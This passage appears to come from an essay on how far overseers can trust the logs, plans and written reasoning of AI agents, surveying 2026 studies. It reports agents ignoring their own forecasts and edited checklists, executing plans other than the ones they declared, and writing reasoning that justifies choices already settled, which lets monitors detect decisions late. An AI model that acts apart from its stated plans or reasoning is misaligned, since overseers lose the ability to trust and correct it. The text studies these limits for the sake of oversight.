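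A predictor that fits its training data perfectly can still mislead a planner. Suppose 99% of the emails in the data reached the right person, mostly because the senders knew whom they meant. An assistant guessing between two people named Anna is more likely to be wrong than those senders were, so a forecast of 99% would understate the risk. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that conditioning a predictor on an action doesn't by itself show how the world would respond to an action nobody took.

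The scorer can fail to use information in a rollout. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) studied robot models that generate a rollout, or imagined future, for each candidate action and score it. Across 11 test conditions, a probe's rankings based on the rollouts had a correlation of 0.19 with the candidates' results, compared with 0.01 for the model's own scorer. The rollouts thus contained a little useful information, but the scorer used almost none of it. It had mainly learned to tell good situations from bad ones, which is little help in comparing actions available in the same situation. Somebody who read only the rollouts could easily believe that they explained the robot's choices.

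The cause of a choice may also lie in the proposer. If a fine-tuned model proposes only sending the contract, sending it twice or deleting it, the planner will choose to send it once, and the log will show a sensible comparison. But the proposer had already left out the option of asking the manager, and it is as opaque as any other fine-tuned model.

### Do the predictions drive the choice?

A language model that makes the final choice can disregard even perfect predictions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that handle text and images, giving them an exact copy of their environment in which to try out actions. The tasks included Sokoban, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. With this simulator available, average success fell for six of the models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly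 for two. GPT-5 used it in only 21% of tasks. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%.

Some agents misread the simulations or kept replanning without making progress, and others overrode the results with their own reasoning. Forcing the agents to simulate before acting made them perform even worse. An auditor of such an agent would have a log full of correct predictions that didn't determine the agent's actions.

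A more direct test is to edit a record and see whether the decision changes. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to checklists, rubrics and similar records, but not to rollouts. In one task, a model marked each item of a chemistry rubric true or false and then gave a total score. If a student earned 3 points for each of two items, the total should be 6. When the researchers changed one of those items to false, the model should have answered 3.

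The 12 models often gave answers that matched their own records but didn't update those answers when the records were edited. On three of the four kinds of task, the share of consistent answers dropped by roughly 20 percentage points when the models also had to answer correctly after the edit. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had to write out the steps of a short program and then state the program's output. Its answer matched its steps in 74% of cases, but matched both before and after an edit in only 16%. Presumably it could work out the answer from the program itself and didn't need the steps. Models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more reliably than edits that corrected one, which is discouraging for a supervisor who wants to fix a bad forecast.

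The problem largely disappeared when the models had to pass the record to an ordinary program that computed the decision. In most of those tests, the gap was under 3 points. WebDreamer also leaves the last step to a program, but the grades still come from a language model, which could base them on how the action sounds. Taking away the predictions removed most of WebDreamer's advantage, so the grades must depend partly on the predictions. To check a single decision, an auditor could replace the rollout with one in which the rival gets the contract and see whether the grade falls.

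An observer also can't assume that a readable plan describes what an agent will do. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a gap between declared and executed plans, and notes that in a common arrangement nothing forces the agent to follow its plan. Plans evidently still influence programming agents. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 runs by such agents and found that reminding them of their plan reduced violations, and that a poor plan was worse than no plan.

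### Written reasoning in model-free systems

Many fine-tuned models now write out their reasoning before they act, and an observer can read that too. The email assistant might write that there are two Annas and that the manager probably means the colleague. This text can be more informative than a planner's log because the model can include any relevant detail. But training doesn't necessarily make the model's action follow from what it wrote.

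Okcu and colleagues tested how closely a model's written reasoning is connected to its choices by interrupting gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and making it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text explicitly stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before the statement. A monitor that waits for the model to state its decision would detect it late, and some of the text written after the preference settles may justify a choice the model has already made.

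However, the reasoning did affect the choice. When the researchers transplanted part of the reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move followed the transplanted text. In this model, editing the hidden states gave them much less control, even though probes could read some of the relevant information there very accurately. The text did not fully account for the model's behaviour, though. In three cases, the model chose to walk into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

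These results come from one fairly small model in a simple world, and newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports lower monitorability.

A planner's log has two advantages over free-form reasoning. It has a place for every option, forecast and score, so a missing forecast is easy to notice, and a program can make the choice depend on the scores. These advantages are smaller when language models write the forecasts and scores. The predictors in *Qwen-AgentWorld* write out long reasoning before they predict what a website or terminal will do, and an observer has as much reason to doubt that reasoning as any other model's.

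### An AI that reads itself

Steiner expected interpretable structure to also benefit an AI that reflects on itself. The email assistant could use its predictor to work out what would happen if the penalty for leaks were higher. It might find that it would ask more questions and delay more contracts, and it could tell the manager before anybody changed the setting. A fine-tuned model could answer the same question in words, but it would have no separate objective to examine.

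WALL-E 2.0 does something similar on a small scale when it writes rules to correct its own failed predictions. It can do this because the predictions are explicit. But the rules cover things like which tools a game requires, and the system doesn't examine its own aims.

Other results suggest that current models would be poor at reading their own parts. Agents misused a perfect simulator in tests by Qian and colleagues, and often ignored edits to their own checklists in tests by Somov and colleagues. Training may help. After DPO on examples of following the edits, Qwen3 8B gave answers consistent with its checklist both before and after an edit in 73% of the chemistry cases, up from 52%.

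*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* considers an AI whose world model includes knowledge of how its own mind works. People could use that knowledge as a manual for interpreting the rest of the AI. The author advises against relying on this, because an AI that understood itself so accurately would probably be capable enough to make reading its mind dangerous.
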